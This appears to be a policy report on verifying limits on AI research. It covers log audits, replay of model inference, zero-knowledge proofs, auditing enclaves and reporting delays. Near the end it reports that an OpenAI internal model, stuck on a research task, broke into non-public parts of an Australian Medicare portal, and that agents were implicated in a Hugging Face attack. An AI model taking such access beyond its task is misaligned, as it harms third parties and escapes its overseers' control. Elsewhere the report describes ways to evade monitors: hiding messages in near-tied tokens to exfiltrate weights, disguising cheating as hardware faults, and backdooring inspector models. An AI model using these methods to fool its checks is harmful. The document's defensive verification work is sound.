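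samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, reports the first results. The method discards values that a cheater could recalculate quickly, so the machine has to produce many more than it stores. Filling 130 gibibytes in a single series would have taken about 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller sections made this much faster. From tests on H200 hardware, Amodo estimates 43 minutes for one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, excluding its disks.

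Disks are the main obstacle to wiping a machine quickly. Amodo's test disk was advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes, and filling the whole terabyte took more than an hour and a half. Filling the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system could take over 24 hours. If the site kept its disks outside the compute trays, behind tapped storage links, the verifier could wipe the trays without waiting for the disks. A 43-minute wipe once a week would use about 0.4 percent of a machine's time, compared with about 14 percent for a 24-hour wipe.

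The security margin is narrow. Amodo assumed a deadline of one millisecond, in which the test processor could perform 40,900 hashes. Recalculating a discarded value would take at least 65,536 hashes, so a processor just over 60 percent faster could do this before the deadline. The verifier would have to set the difficulty based on the fastest hardware the prover might use.

One millisecond is also at least 500 times as long as Cankaya's estimate for fetching data from another server, so a machine could store its values elsewhere and still meet the deadline. To prevent this, the parties would have to disconnect the machine during the test or wipe every connected machine at once, which would also stop the prover from moving hidden data from one machine to the next.

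Some memory will remain unwiped because the machine needs an operating system and drivers to perform the wipe. Amodo expects to reduce the unwiped memory to less than one gibibyte, but it has not yet worked out how to wipe network switches and other devices. One gibibyte could hold about 500 million 16-bit weights, far fewer than a frontier model has, but it is more than enough for the code and results of a research project.

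## Auditing the log by sampling and replay

Even if the log accounts for everything the machines did, the verifier still has to check that the entries are true. Suppose each record contains one request to the model and its answer. Cankaya cites a study of commercial traffic in which the average request had about 5,400 tokens and the average answer 600. With answers of that length, the example site would produce 2,500 records a second, or about 6.5 billion in a 30-day month, so the verifier can open only a small random sample.

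An audit of one month could follow these steps:

1. The month's last checkpoint reaches the verifier. Both sides then generate a random number together, by the method the gateway uses for packet headers, and use it to pick 3,000 commitments. The prover cannot know in advance which records an auditor will open, and the verifier cannot choose the ones that would most interest its spies.
2. The prover supplies the plaintext of each record and the proof that links it to the checkpoint. Missing plaintext counts as a failure.
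3. An auditing environment, an isolated set of machines that releases only an agreed verdict, hashes the plaintext and compares the result with the commitment.
4. The environment replays the computation by running the declared model on the recorded input.
5. An inspector agent judges whether the agreement permitted the work.
6. The environment releases the verdict, for example how many records passed, failed or remained unclear.

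### How many records to open

Let p be the share of records that contain a violation. One random draw misses with probability 1 − p, and n draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of records in violation | 1,000 samples | 3,000 samples | 30,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

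As a rule of thumb, a 95 percent chance takes about 3/p samples.

The formula does not include the size of the site, because each draw is as likely to hit a violation in a long log as in a short one if the same fraction of records are violations. Opening 3,000 records has a 95.2 percent chance of finding at least one violation when 100 of 100,000 records are violations, and a 95.0 percent chance when 6.5 million of 6.5 billion are.

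However, the same share of records means more cheating at a larger site. At the example site, 0.1 percent of the records is the full-time output of 30 agents. A prover who needed only 200 forbidden requests in a month could scatter them among the 6.5 billion records, and the verifier would have to open about 100 million records for a 95 percent chance of finding one.

The verifier can reduce this problem by auditing large jobs separately. The site's declared experiments use 48,000 accelerator-hours a day, so they can include fewer than 70 runs of 10²¹ operations each day. Auditors could examine the code and settings of every job that size and rely on random sampling for smaller jobs and ordinary requests.

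Sampling cannot find work that the prover never logged, because a missing record has no commitment to draw. That remains a task for reconciliation.

### Errors of judgment

The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every violation it sees. If it recognises only half of them, the effective share falls from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, and 3,000 samples give about a 78 percent chance of catching a violation. Doubling the sample to 6,000 brings the chance back to 95 percent.

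A larger sample helps only if the inspector's errors are random. If the prover has tested a disguise in advance and it always fools the inspector, checking more records will not expose it.

False alarms are a bigger practical problem. If the inspector wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent records, an audit of 3,000 produces about 30 false alarms. If 0.1 percent of records are violations, the sample contains three on average, and the inspector recognises one or two of them. About 95 percent of the flags would be wrong. An honest prover would also receive about 30 flags, and chance alone would move that number by five or six in either direction, so the total is almost useless for distinguishing a guilty prover from an honest one.

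Each flag therefore needs a second review, by human inspectors or a different model. If this review clears 99 percent of the wrongly flagged records, the expected number of false alarms falls from 30 to 0.3. The improvement would be smaller if the two reviews used similar models, because they may wrongly flag the same records.

### Why a replay may not match

An accurate record can also fail the replay, because computers round numbers and the rounded sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000. It rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds another 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. An accelerator adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests in the batch.

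These tiny differences occasionally change which token the model picks, and every later token is then based on different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model was given the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose its top-ranked token.

An auditor can keep one difference from spreading to later tokens by feeding the whole recorded text to the model and checking which token it would generate next at each position. This is also faster than regenerating the text, often by a factor of three to five, because the model processes the tokens in parallel.

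The results of an agent's tools need separate treatment. If agent 2071 logged an 18 percent gain in speed and a new test shows 17.6 percent, the difference doesn't necessarily mean that anyone lied. The parties would have to agree on a tolerance for each kind of measurement.

### Exact replay

Cankaya found that most of the apparent randomness disappears if the auditor knows how the prover ran the model. He used ordinary inference software without special settings. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when he used the same chip type, software versions, number format, batch size and division of the model across chips. Runs on Nvidia A100 chips rented from two cloud companies also matched.

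The exception was software in which parallel parts of a calculation add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found this only in some of the code for models whose weights are stored as integers. The number of other requests in a batch affected the output, but their contents did not, so an auditor does not have to read them.

His software emulator runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the rounding. In tests on a 4-billion-parameter model with a 4,000-token text, it matched all 71 million intermediate values he compared in an attention block. It failed in one case, on H100 chips with 100-token texts, where 37.9 percent of the values in one step differed. Nvidia's library had switched to a proprietary program that the emulator did not model. *Hawkeye* (2026) reports similar simulators that matched the chips exactly in 100,000 random multiplications of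 small matrices.

When a replay can match the original calculation exactly, the prover can log a hash of one internal result from near the end of the calculation, and the auditor can compare it with the hash from the replay. A mismatch can reveal unreported requests in a batch, but the test can miss them because neighbouring batch sizes sometimes give identical results. Batch size made no difference when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

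The auditor also needs either the same type of chip or an exact emulator. When Cankaya replayed A100 work on an H100 without emulation, the effect of a wrong batch size was no larger than the ordinary difference between the chips. A different way of compressing the weights was still noticeable, with an effect more than 20 times as large as that difference.

Replay takes little compute because the sample is small. For 3,200 records of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya calculates about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. One accelerator at the example site's assumed speed could do this in under three hours. About three large ordinary processors could do the raw arithmetic in a day, but emulating the order of additions would require at least ten times as many.

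The evidence so far covers only inference, and the emulator has not yet reproduced mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and make up most frontier models. Training software often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, so a replay may not exactly match the original run. Developers have versions that use a fixed order, and an agreement could require them for any experiment that the verifier may want to replay.

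### Statistical replay

Karvonen and colleagues accept small mismatches and test whether there are too many. A model gives every possible next token a score, and common inference software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a random-number generator that starts from a number called a seed. An auditor with the same seed can recreate the noise, so an honest prover's tokens should differ from the auditor's only because of rounding.

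For each token, the auditor measures how far the prover's choice falls below the auditor's own top choice, and averages this gap over many tokens. The prover must not choose the seed, because it could then try different seeds until the model wrote the text it wanted.

The researchers tested three open models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, generating about a million tokens in each of nine configurations per model. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. With false alarms limited to 1 percent, the test detected almost perfectly within 300 tokens whether someone had compressed the model's weights to four bits. Compressing the attention data that a model stores as it generates text is a milder change, and detecting it took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

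Mixed hardware weakened the test. When honest runs of the largest model could come from either A100 or H200 chips, the test failed to reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of the output. It also missed a simulated fault that replaced 1 percent of the model's token choices with a random pick from its top two. Using the same hardware on both sides solved both problems.

A variant compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal state and detects four-bit compression of the model from two tokens. But these fingerprints don't prove that the model wrote the text, because a prover could write an innocent transcript by hand, run it through the approved model and record matching fingerprints. The seed-based test makes this much harder, because invented text would rarely match the tokens that the seed selects.

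The statistical test is easier to introduce in a first agreement because it works with existing software and tolerates some variation in hardware. Exact replay is worth the extra records when the verifier suspects that a batch contained hidden requests, because those requests may not visibly affect which tokens are chosen.

### Messages hidden in the answers

A prover can also use small mismatches to get hidden messages past the gateway, for example by choosing between two tokens that are almost tied. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) estimates how likely each token is under honest rounding and flags the unlikely ones.

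The paper reports that, on a model with 30 billion parameters, this leaves an attacker less than 0.5 percent of the traffic to use. At a site that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The abstract gives the false-alarm rate as under 0.01 (1 percent), but the list of contributions gives 0.01 percent, which would mean a hundredth as many alarms to investigate.

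The remaining 5 gigabytes a day would still be far more than a research finding needs, so this defence has the same weakness as the gateway.

### Separating faults from cheating

Cankaya's idea of agreed steps of increasing disclosure could work as follows when a record fails the replay:

1. The auditor repeats the replay on another machine. An error in the auditor's own hardware will usually disappear.
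2. It tries other plausible settings. If the output matches the previous version of the software, someone may have updated the records late. If it matches a larger batch, requests may be missing.
3. The prover opens more records from the same machine, hour and task. A failing accelerator would spoil many unrelated tasks, while cheating is more likely to follow one task or team from machine to machine.
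4. The parties compare the number of failures with the fault rate that they measured in a trial period. If ordinary faults spoil one record in 100,000, two or more failures among 3,000 would occur by chance in only about one audit in 2,300.
5. If the failures remain unexplained, inspectors examine the machine and interview the staff who run it. Under the rule that Baker and colleagues borrow from nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal counts against the prover.

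A patient cheater could make its violations look like faults from a failing accelerator and keep them below the ordinary fault rate. At the example site, a fault rate of one record in 100,000 is about 2,200 records a day. The parties should therefore treat the agreed fault rate as an upper limit on how much cheating the audit may miss, and try to lower it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Replay requires the prover to load its weights onto machines that the verifier accepts. A zero-knowledge proof removes this requirement. The prover publishes a commitment to the weights and attaches a proof to each answer. Anyone can then check, without learning the weights, that the committed model produced the answer.

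The check takes less work than the original computation because it uses random tests. Much of a model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. To check a claimed product C of the matrices A and B, a verifier can choose a random list of numbers r and compare C × r with A × (B × r). This takes far fewer steps than multiplying A by B, and a wrong C would almost certainly fail. Proof systems apply related tests to the whole computation. The prover must commit to a very large number of intermediate values, so producing the proof takes a lot of computation.

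Karvonen and colleagues report that in 2024 a system called zkLLM took 986 seconds to prepare commitments and then 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. Proving a 2,000-token answer one token at a time, at 803 seconds each, would take more than 18 days.

Anthropic and academic collaborators released a much faster system, FlashProve, in November 2026. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model from Meta that has about 400 billion parameters and uses roughly 17 billion of them per token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could become one of the tools for verifying limits on the pace of AI development.

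Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives these figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 megabytes for a 1,024-token request |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Preparation | 39 minutes per model, enough for about 16 million requests |
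| Overhead per chip | About 72 times ordinary inference, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

Proving all of the agents' output would still be impractical. Each H100 could prove about 110 tokens a second, so the example site would need about 13,600 of them, more than it has in total. Sampling makes the work manageable, since one H100 could prove 3,000 requests of 1,024 tokens in about eight hours. But FlashProve cannot handle requests over 1,024 tokens, and a typical request in Cankaya's figures is about six times that long.

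FlashProve also leaves several things unproven:

- The proof covers a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while ordinary inference uses rounded decimals. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary answers matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. An honest prover would have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser test.
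- By default, a proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after the recorded text. An optional setting checks every token in the answer by a looser standard. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, which describes a competing system, adds that FlashProve does not check random sampling and accepts an answer that someone has cut short.
- The proof hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and the time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.
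- The researchers used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove the security of the protocol. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system.

Solberg's own system covers every token, the random sampling and the point where the answer stops, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. Proving 4,096 tokens on a 32-billion-parameter model took 92.5 seconds on one chip. However, the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. The whole-number version of the model also picked the same top token as the original at only 86.3 percent of positions.

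*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent project despite its name, would instead prove random parts of the ordinary computation and allow for rounding. At the default settings, a prover could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 percent would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

Proofs of training are a separate problem. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a prototype for language models, with results for sequences of 512 tokens.

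None of these proofs shows that the prover logged all its work or had a permitted purpose. FlashProve's checker also needs the prompt and the answer in readable form. A research agent's prompts and answers may be as secret as the weights, so the prover would still want the check to run in an isolated environment.

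## Protecting trade secrets and military information

An audit of the example site opens thousands of records a month, some of which will contain information that the prover would never show a rival. The table lists the secrets in a complete agent log and what the verifier could infer from the size, time and number of entries alone.

| Secret | Where it appears | What sizes, times and counts still reveal |
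|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Storage traffic and saved models | Roughly how large the model is |
| Architecture and training methods | Code changes and job settings | How many experiments the prover runs and how long they last |
| Customer data | Prompts and answers | When customers are active and whether demand is growing |
| Security flaws that agents have found | Tool calls and results | Little, unless an entry has a label such as "security test" |
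| Military tasks | Prompts and task-givers | A surge in use before an operation |
| Pace and volume of work | Times and entry numbers | Almost everything |

The logs reveal the volume of activity even when their content is hidden, because the taps produce more hashes when traffic rises and each checkpoint covers a known number of entries. War on the Rocks warns that a series of such totals may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, particularly if a rival combines them with data on power use, satellite images and hiring. The rival can also store the totals until it has better tools for analysing them.

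The prover could hide changes in its activity level by adding dummy traffic and dummy log entries, so that hashes and entries appear at a constant rate. The example site averages 2,500 records a second, and padding the log to a steady 5,000 would add about 7 gigabytes of hashes a day. Half the entries would then be dummies, so an auditor would have to sample 6,000 to get about 3,000 real ones.

Reconciliation is harder to protect because it uses hourly totals for each pod. The parties could feed signed meter readings into the auditing environment, do the sums there, and release only whether the unexplained remainder was within the limit.

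### Commitments, redaction and selective disclosure

Commitments are the simplest way to protect the content of log entries. The verifier holds only a hash of each entry, so it learns nothing about the entry but also cannot tell whether the work was permitted. The other protections let the verifier check more.

To redact fields, the prover hashes each part of an entry separately and reveals only some parts. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for controlling and logging what AI agents do, keeps the agent's call in the log but replaces sensitive values with commitments. Mobile driving licences use a similar method. The issuer signs a list of hashes, one for each field, and the holder chooses which fields to show. *A Security Analysis of Verifiable Credential Verification Pipelines* (2026) describes using a random number to protect each field, as in other commitments.

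Redaction can also be permanent. *aiAuthZ* (2026), another logging system for agents, lets the operator erase old content while keeping its hashes, and it logs each erasure.

For agent 2071's attention kernel, the prover might show the job's start time and number of accelerators but hide the prompt and code. That would be enough to check a rule about who may start large jobs, but not to judge what the kernel was for.

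Selective disclosure reveals a few entries in full and keeps the rest hidden. A Merkle proof links each revealed entry to the checkpoint. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) adds a separate encryption key for each event, calculated by the recorder from a master key and the event's number. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot work out the others. However, if a court or government forces the operator to hand over the master key, whoever holds it can read every event from the period that key covers.

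The auditor still reads the chosen entries. A monthly sample of 3,000 records, at 6,000 tokens each, would give the verifier 18 million tokens of its rival's work. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a draft standard for work shared between people and agents, acknowledges that it has not fully solved the problem of keeping logged content confidential. It advises operators to keep sensitive material out of permanent entries and refer to it by hash.

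### Inside the auditing environment

An auditing environment lets machines read the plaintext while the verifier receives only a verdict. Cankaya would put it inside the prover's data center, where it might occupy as few as three server racks.

1. The prover, the verifier and a third party each supply a small cluster of machines. The clusters come from separate supply chains and share as little hardware design and software as possible, so that one flaw is unlikely to affect all three.
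2. The verifier sends in the hashes it wants to check over a one-way link. The sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. The prover monitors the fiber for any light travelling backwards.
3. The prover supplies the matching plaintext, its manifest entries and the settings needed for replay. Splitters deliver identical copies of all inputs to the three clusters.
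4. Each cluster checks the hashes, replays the computation and runs the inspection software. In every cluster, a small, simple processor supervises the fast accelerators. It gives them the inputs but withholds the output that the prover claimed, so a sabotaged accelerator cannot just repeat the claim.
5. The clusters compare verdicts. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and the parties investigate.
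6. If they agree, the verdict leaves through the prover's retransmission equipment, as the taps' hashes do. A clean audit releases only the hashes that the verifier challenged. A failed one can point to the hashes of the suspicious records.

The verifier relies on its own cluster to report a violation, and the prover relies on its own cluster to block any information the parties have not agreed to release. The prover could make its cluster return a different result to suppress a finding of a violation, but the mismatch would start an investigation. The third party's cluster can help show which machine was at fault.

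Requiring identical verdicts is a problem for judgments about purpose, because three different inspector agents would often disagree about borderline records and every disagreement would look like a fault. Running the same inspector model on all three clusters, with exact arithmetic, would prevent this, but a backdoor in that model would affect all three verdicts. One compromise is to use a single model for each audit, chosen at random from several that both sides have tested.

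A simpler design runs the whole audit in one trusted execution environment. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes this for safety tests, keeping both the model's weights and the test questions confidential. It also requires that no data remain from one run to the next, since leftover data could carry a hidden message. However, the design needs a chip that both sides trust.

### How much may leak

Someone who had sabotaged the verifier's cluster could make it fail a comparison on purpose, and the wrong verdict would leak information even if no other data left the room. Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as one bit of leakage and wants the parties to agree on a fault rate above which they would suspect sabotage.

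Even one bit, such as whether a fault occurred, can reveal a valuable secret. If the cluster failed only when the prover's code contained a particular training method, the verifier would learn whether its rival had discovered that method. If the verifier also learned which of 3,000 records had caused the fault, the record's identity could reveal another 11 or 12 bits. The environment should therefore report faults only at the end of an audit, without identifying the record to anyone outside.

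Cankaya thinks limiting hidden channels to less than about a kilobit per second is a realistic target for the prover's ordinary servers. Inside the auditing environment, he thinks leaking even a few bits could matter, because machines controlled by the verifier work directly on the weights and training data. He has not settled how much leakage to allow. He would also like to have few auditing environments, since each is another place where secrets could leak, but sharing one between sites would mean moving secrets out of the buildings that now hold them.

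Permitted answers also leak information. Rowstron points out that a verifier could ask for a secret key one bit at a time. His limit of 40 questions prevents this within one session, but a 256-bit key would take only seven sessions, so the parties also need a yearly limit. He suggests giving every answer after the same delay, such as 20 minutes, so that the response time reveals nothing. If rival states use the environment, both sides should also have to sign each inspection program before it runs. Otherwise, the verifier could submit a test whose pass or fail result revealed some detail of the prover's model.

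### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Warhead inspectors face a similar problem. Measuring a warhead's gamma rays can confirm what it is, but a detailed measurement may reveal its design. An information barrier takes the measurement and shows the inspector only the conclusion.

CIVET, which Brookhaven National Laboratory developed in the early 1990s, and TRIS, which Sandia National Laboratories completed in 2001, are well-documented examples. Both had simpler tasks than auditing an agent log.

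| | CIVET | TRIS | Auditing environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret input | A detailed gamma-ray spectrum | A coarser spectrum, reduced to 17 numbers | Prompts, answers, code and weights |
| Hardware | One custom board with an 80186 processor | Two small computers in a welded steel case | Three clusters with accelerators |
| Software | Fixed program, no operating system | Fixed program | Programs that can change with the rules |
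| Result | Go or no-go | Match or no match | An agreed verdict |
| Source of trust | Both sides inspect the device | The host supplies it and the inspector checks it | Each side relies on its own cluster |

In CIVET, one memory card held the program, and the inspecting side supplied another with check data. The board compared each instruction with the inspector's data before running it and stopped if they did not match, according to *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001). *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* reports that US teams used CIVET on warheads and components in exercises and demonstrations.

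TRIS compares an item with a stored template of a genuine one. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes two processors separated by a steel plate. The "red" processor handles the secret measurement, and the "black" one runs the inspector's keypad and display. During a measurement, only whole-number codes pass between them, sent as light through pinholes in the plate. Each code selects a prewritten message for the display, so the spectrum itself cannot be sent.

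In warhead inspections, protecting the weapon's design took priority, so the host country had to supply the equipment, and the inspector had to check that the host had not rigged it. With TRIS, one such device, the inspector enters a number, the device hashes its software together with that number, and the inspector compares the resulting hash with one from a trusted copy of the software. A scanner also checks the unique crystal patterns in the welds of the device's case.

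Every added component gives a cheater another hiding place. Russian experts who studied CIVET with Vanier and colleagues recommended looking for memory chips disguised as capacitors and checking participants' glasses and hearing aids. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* identifies two weaknesses in the first TRIS, an instrument outside the protected case and a chip holding data that the software check did not cover. For the third version, described in *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*, Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024) arranged the circuit boards to make them easier for inspectors to X-ray.

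After almost thirty years, there was still no widely accepted system for inspecting nuclear warheads. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a prototype built around the 6502, a processor with about 4,200 transistors whose designers never imagined it would be used to inspect warheads. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many.

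This history supports Cankaya's decision to use three separately trusted clusters instead of one machine that everyone trusts. It also suggests starting with audits that check a replay against a logged output. Such a check is like matching a template, and both sides can agree on the test in advance, but no template exists for the purpose of an agent's work.

### Military work

The parties have to decide separately whether the log covers military work. Cankaya considers strong verification especially necessary if military AI systems are not exempt. The United States and China have not yet had to decide, because their new AI dialogue includes no verification or enforcement (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the two countries' November understanding on human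 involvement in military decisions did not appear in any written statement.

Exempting whole sites is the easiest option to negotiate, but it reduces the verifier's confidence the most. An exempt site with 1,000 accelerators could run about 1,000 experiments a month, each using 10²¹ operations, or 4,000 hidden agents. That is several times what a power meter with a 3 percent error could miss. The agreement could at least limit the number of chips at exempt sites.

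Past nuclear treaties involved a similar compromise. They focused on missiles and bombers partly because verifying the dismantlement of warheads risked revealing their designs, according to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*. But a limit on missiles also restricts how many warheads a state can deliver, while limiting chips does not show whether the permitted chips are being used for forbidden research.

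Managed access lets inspectors answer a specific question while the host conceals everything else. They might confirm that a server holds an approved model without seeing any prompts. This would give the verifier more confidence than an exemption would, but the host could wipe the machines while the two sides argued over the visit. Sending cryptographic commitments off-site beforehand would prevent the host from rewriting the record undetected during the delay.

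Under the strictest option, the same rules would apply, but the environment could release just one verdict a quarter for all sites together, so that the verifier would not learn which sites did military work. This would preserve most of the verifier's confidence, but a failed verdict would not identify the site responsible, and finding it would require further disclosure. The verifier's cluster would also have to read military prompts, which few defense ministries are likely to accept.

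A workable compromise would require the full log wherever the prover trains models, but exempt a limited number of chips that only run approved models. Taps and memory checks could confirm that no training took place on the exempt chips. The verifier would still have little evidence about whether agents on those chips were designing experiments to run elsewhere.

### Whether AI research should be secret

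Plan A avoids much of this machinery by making research public. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, describes the principle that anyone could see roughly what an AI company's researchers see and run the same experiments. The weights and customers' data would remain secret, even from the researchers.

METR questioned AI companies about the risk of losing control of their systems. It had to justify each question in advance, and the companies could redact the answers. For months, only a few METR staff could discuss all the material. A friend of the project's leader compared the process to checking a building's security by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

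The same criticism applies to an auditing environment, which can be used to check only for things that somebody thought to look for. New software can search old records, but the prover has to approve the software. If the research were public, outside scientists could notice a dangerous practice that no rule mentioned, and rival companies would have a reason to report it.

One objection is that published methods would also help secret projects. The Plan A scenario itself describes a breakthrough in learning on the job as a potential "huge gift" to them. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, Kokotajlo answers that a project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the public ones. His argument depends on governments finding nearly all the chips.

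Competition is a bigger obstacle. The METR author concedes that the plan would essentially wipe out the companies' valuable intellectual property and require the United States to give up much of its lead. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would accept such an intrusive agreement either, because China may not expect to fall behind. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

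The same critique warns that taps giving governments readable access would let them monitor almost everything people do with AI. The plan would guarantee that consumers' conversations are not stored, but only on chips equivalent to at most 100,000 H100s worldwide. The plan's author replied that much more private use would be acceptable and that the alternatives carry a greater risk of surveillance. Taps that release only hashes would keep conversations hidden from a foreign verifier, but a government could still demand the conversations from its own companies.

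War on the Rocks (August 2026) questions whether better monitoring can resolve the conflict over secrecy. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections created opportunities for spying. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. The article argues that AI would make this problem worse. Each gain in assurance may expose more secrets, while limiting exposure leaves doubt that domestic opponents can use to demand more access.

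This argument is strongest for data that the verifier can keep and reanalyze, such as power readings or hourly totals. Better analysis reveals little more from a yes-or-no verdict, so the auditing environment would weaken the cycle if it withstood attack. An unexplained failure would still create pressure for access.

The METR piece predicts that governments will settle for less than full transparency, probably by relying on outside auditors, some of whom would work inside the companies. These auditors could ask follow-up questions, which a fixed verdict does not allow, but they would have to come from a country or organisation that both sides trusted with the answers.

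## Delayed audit or real-time checks

An audit may prove that a forbidden experiment took place, but by then the prover may have had the result for weeks. A designer must therefore decide how soon the verifier needs to know, and which checks to run during the work.

### The parts of a delay

The time between a violation and a response has four parts:

1. Waiting until a sample includes the violation and the inspector recognises it.
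2. Retrieving the plaintext, replaying the work and reading the record.
3. Settling whether the problem was a fault or cheating.
4. Deciding on a political response.

Suppose auditors at the example site open 700 random records every week, and one record in 1,000 belongs to a forbidden project. By the sampling formula, each audit has about a 50 percent chance of catching the project. Detection takes an average of 1 / 0.5 = 2 audits, so a project that starts just after an audit runs for an average of two weeks before the verifier detects it. About one such project in eight would still be undetected after three weeks.

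Auditing more often helps only a little. Splitting the same 700 records into seven daily audits would cut the average wait from 14 days to between ten and eleven. Doubling the weekly sample would cut it to just over nine. A project that finishes within a week is covered by only one weekly draw, so about half of such projects would go undetected unless someone sampled that week's records again later.

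If reading the records takes two more days, the dispute over the cause takes two weeks, and governments need a month to agree on a response, the total is 60 days. Less than a quarter of that is spent waiting for the sample, so faster auditing alone would not shorten the delay much. The parties can agree on a response sooner if they decide beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what happens next, as in the hypothetical agreement examined in War on the Rocks.

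### The Medicare portal and Hugging Face

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research government spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model had trouble finding the figures, then found a way into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and examined system information and source code. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

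Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The day counts below start from June 18, which was already June 19 in Australia.

| Event | Date | Days since the breach | Reason for the delay before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By August 12 | 55 | OpenAI began reviewing old records only after the Hugging Face attack in July |
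| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | September 10 | 84 | The company wanted more facts first |
| Agency staff see the email | September 11 | 85 | They checked that inbox once a day |
| The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | September 15 | 89 | A weekend passed, and staff had to test the claim |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | September 19 | 93 | The agency had rated the impact as low and briefed its own minister's office first |

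OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack much faster. According to the company's technical report, the attack ran from July 11 to 13, Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. By then, OpenAI could compare its records with a public account of a specific break-in. Services Australia, by contrast, had not noticed the Medicare breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might not have come to light without the company's email.

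The Medicare case is the closer comparison for a treaty because forbidden research inside the prover's own data center has no outside victim to report it. The case is milder than a treaty violation would be, since OpenAI had no agreement to break and chose to report what it found.

Kwon said that OpenAI had learned to notify people even when it had only partial information, and its next Australian case supports this. The company told the New South Wales government about unauthorised access to old bushfire data after a 48-hour review, according to Sada El-Balad's *كارثة بـ500 ألف دولار يوميا.. OpenAI تنفق ثروة لكشف ما فعله وكلاؤها*. But the access dated from June, so finding it had still taken months.

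Reporting deadlines have the same limit. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July, would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. A similar rule might have eliminated most of the 29 days between August 12 and September 10, but it would not have shortened the wait before OpenAI looked at the records.

The political response took longer still. Australia's government announced plans in November for mandatory reporting and an AI regulator, with legislation due in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

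### How much can change in 60 days

One common measure of AI progress is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, a 60-day delay covers a rise of

2^(60/122) ≈ 1.4.

A ten-hour limit would become 14 hours after 60 days. Over the 84 days that OpenAI took to notify Services Australia, it would rise 1.6-fold. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues give slower doubling times of seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity. At those rates, the 60-day rise would be about 1.2-fold for software development and 1.3-fold for cybersecurity.

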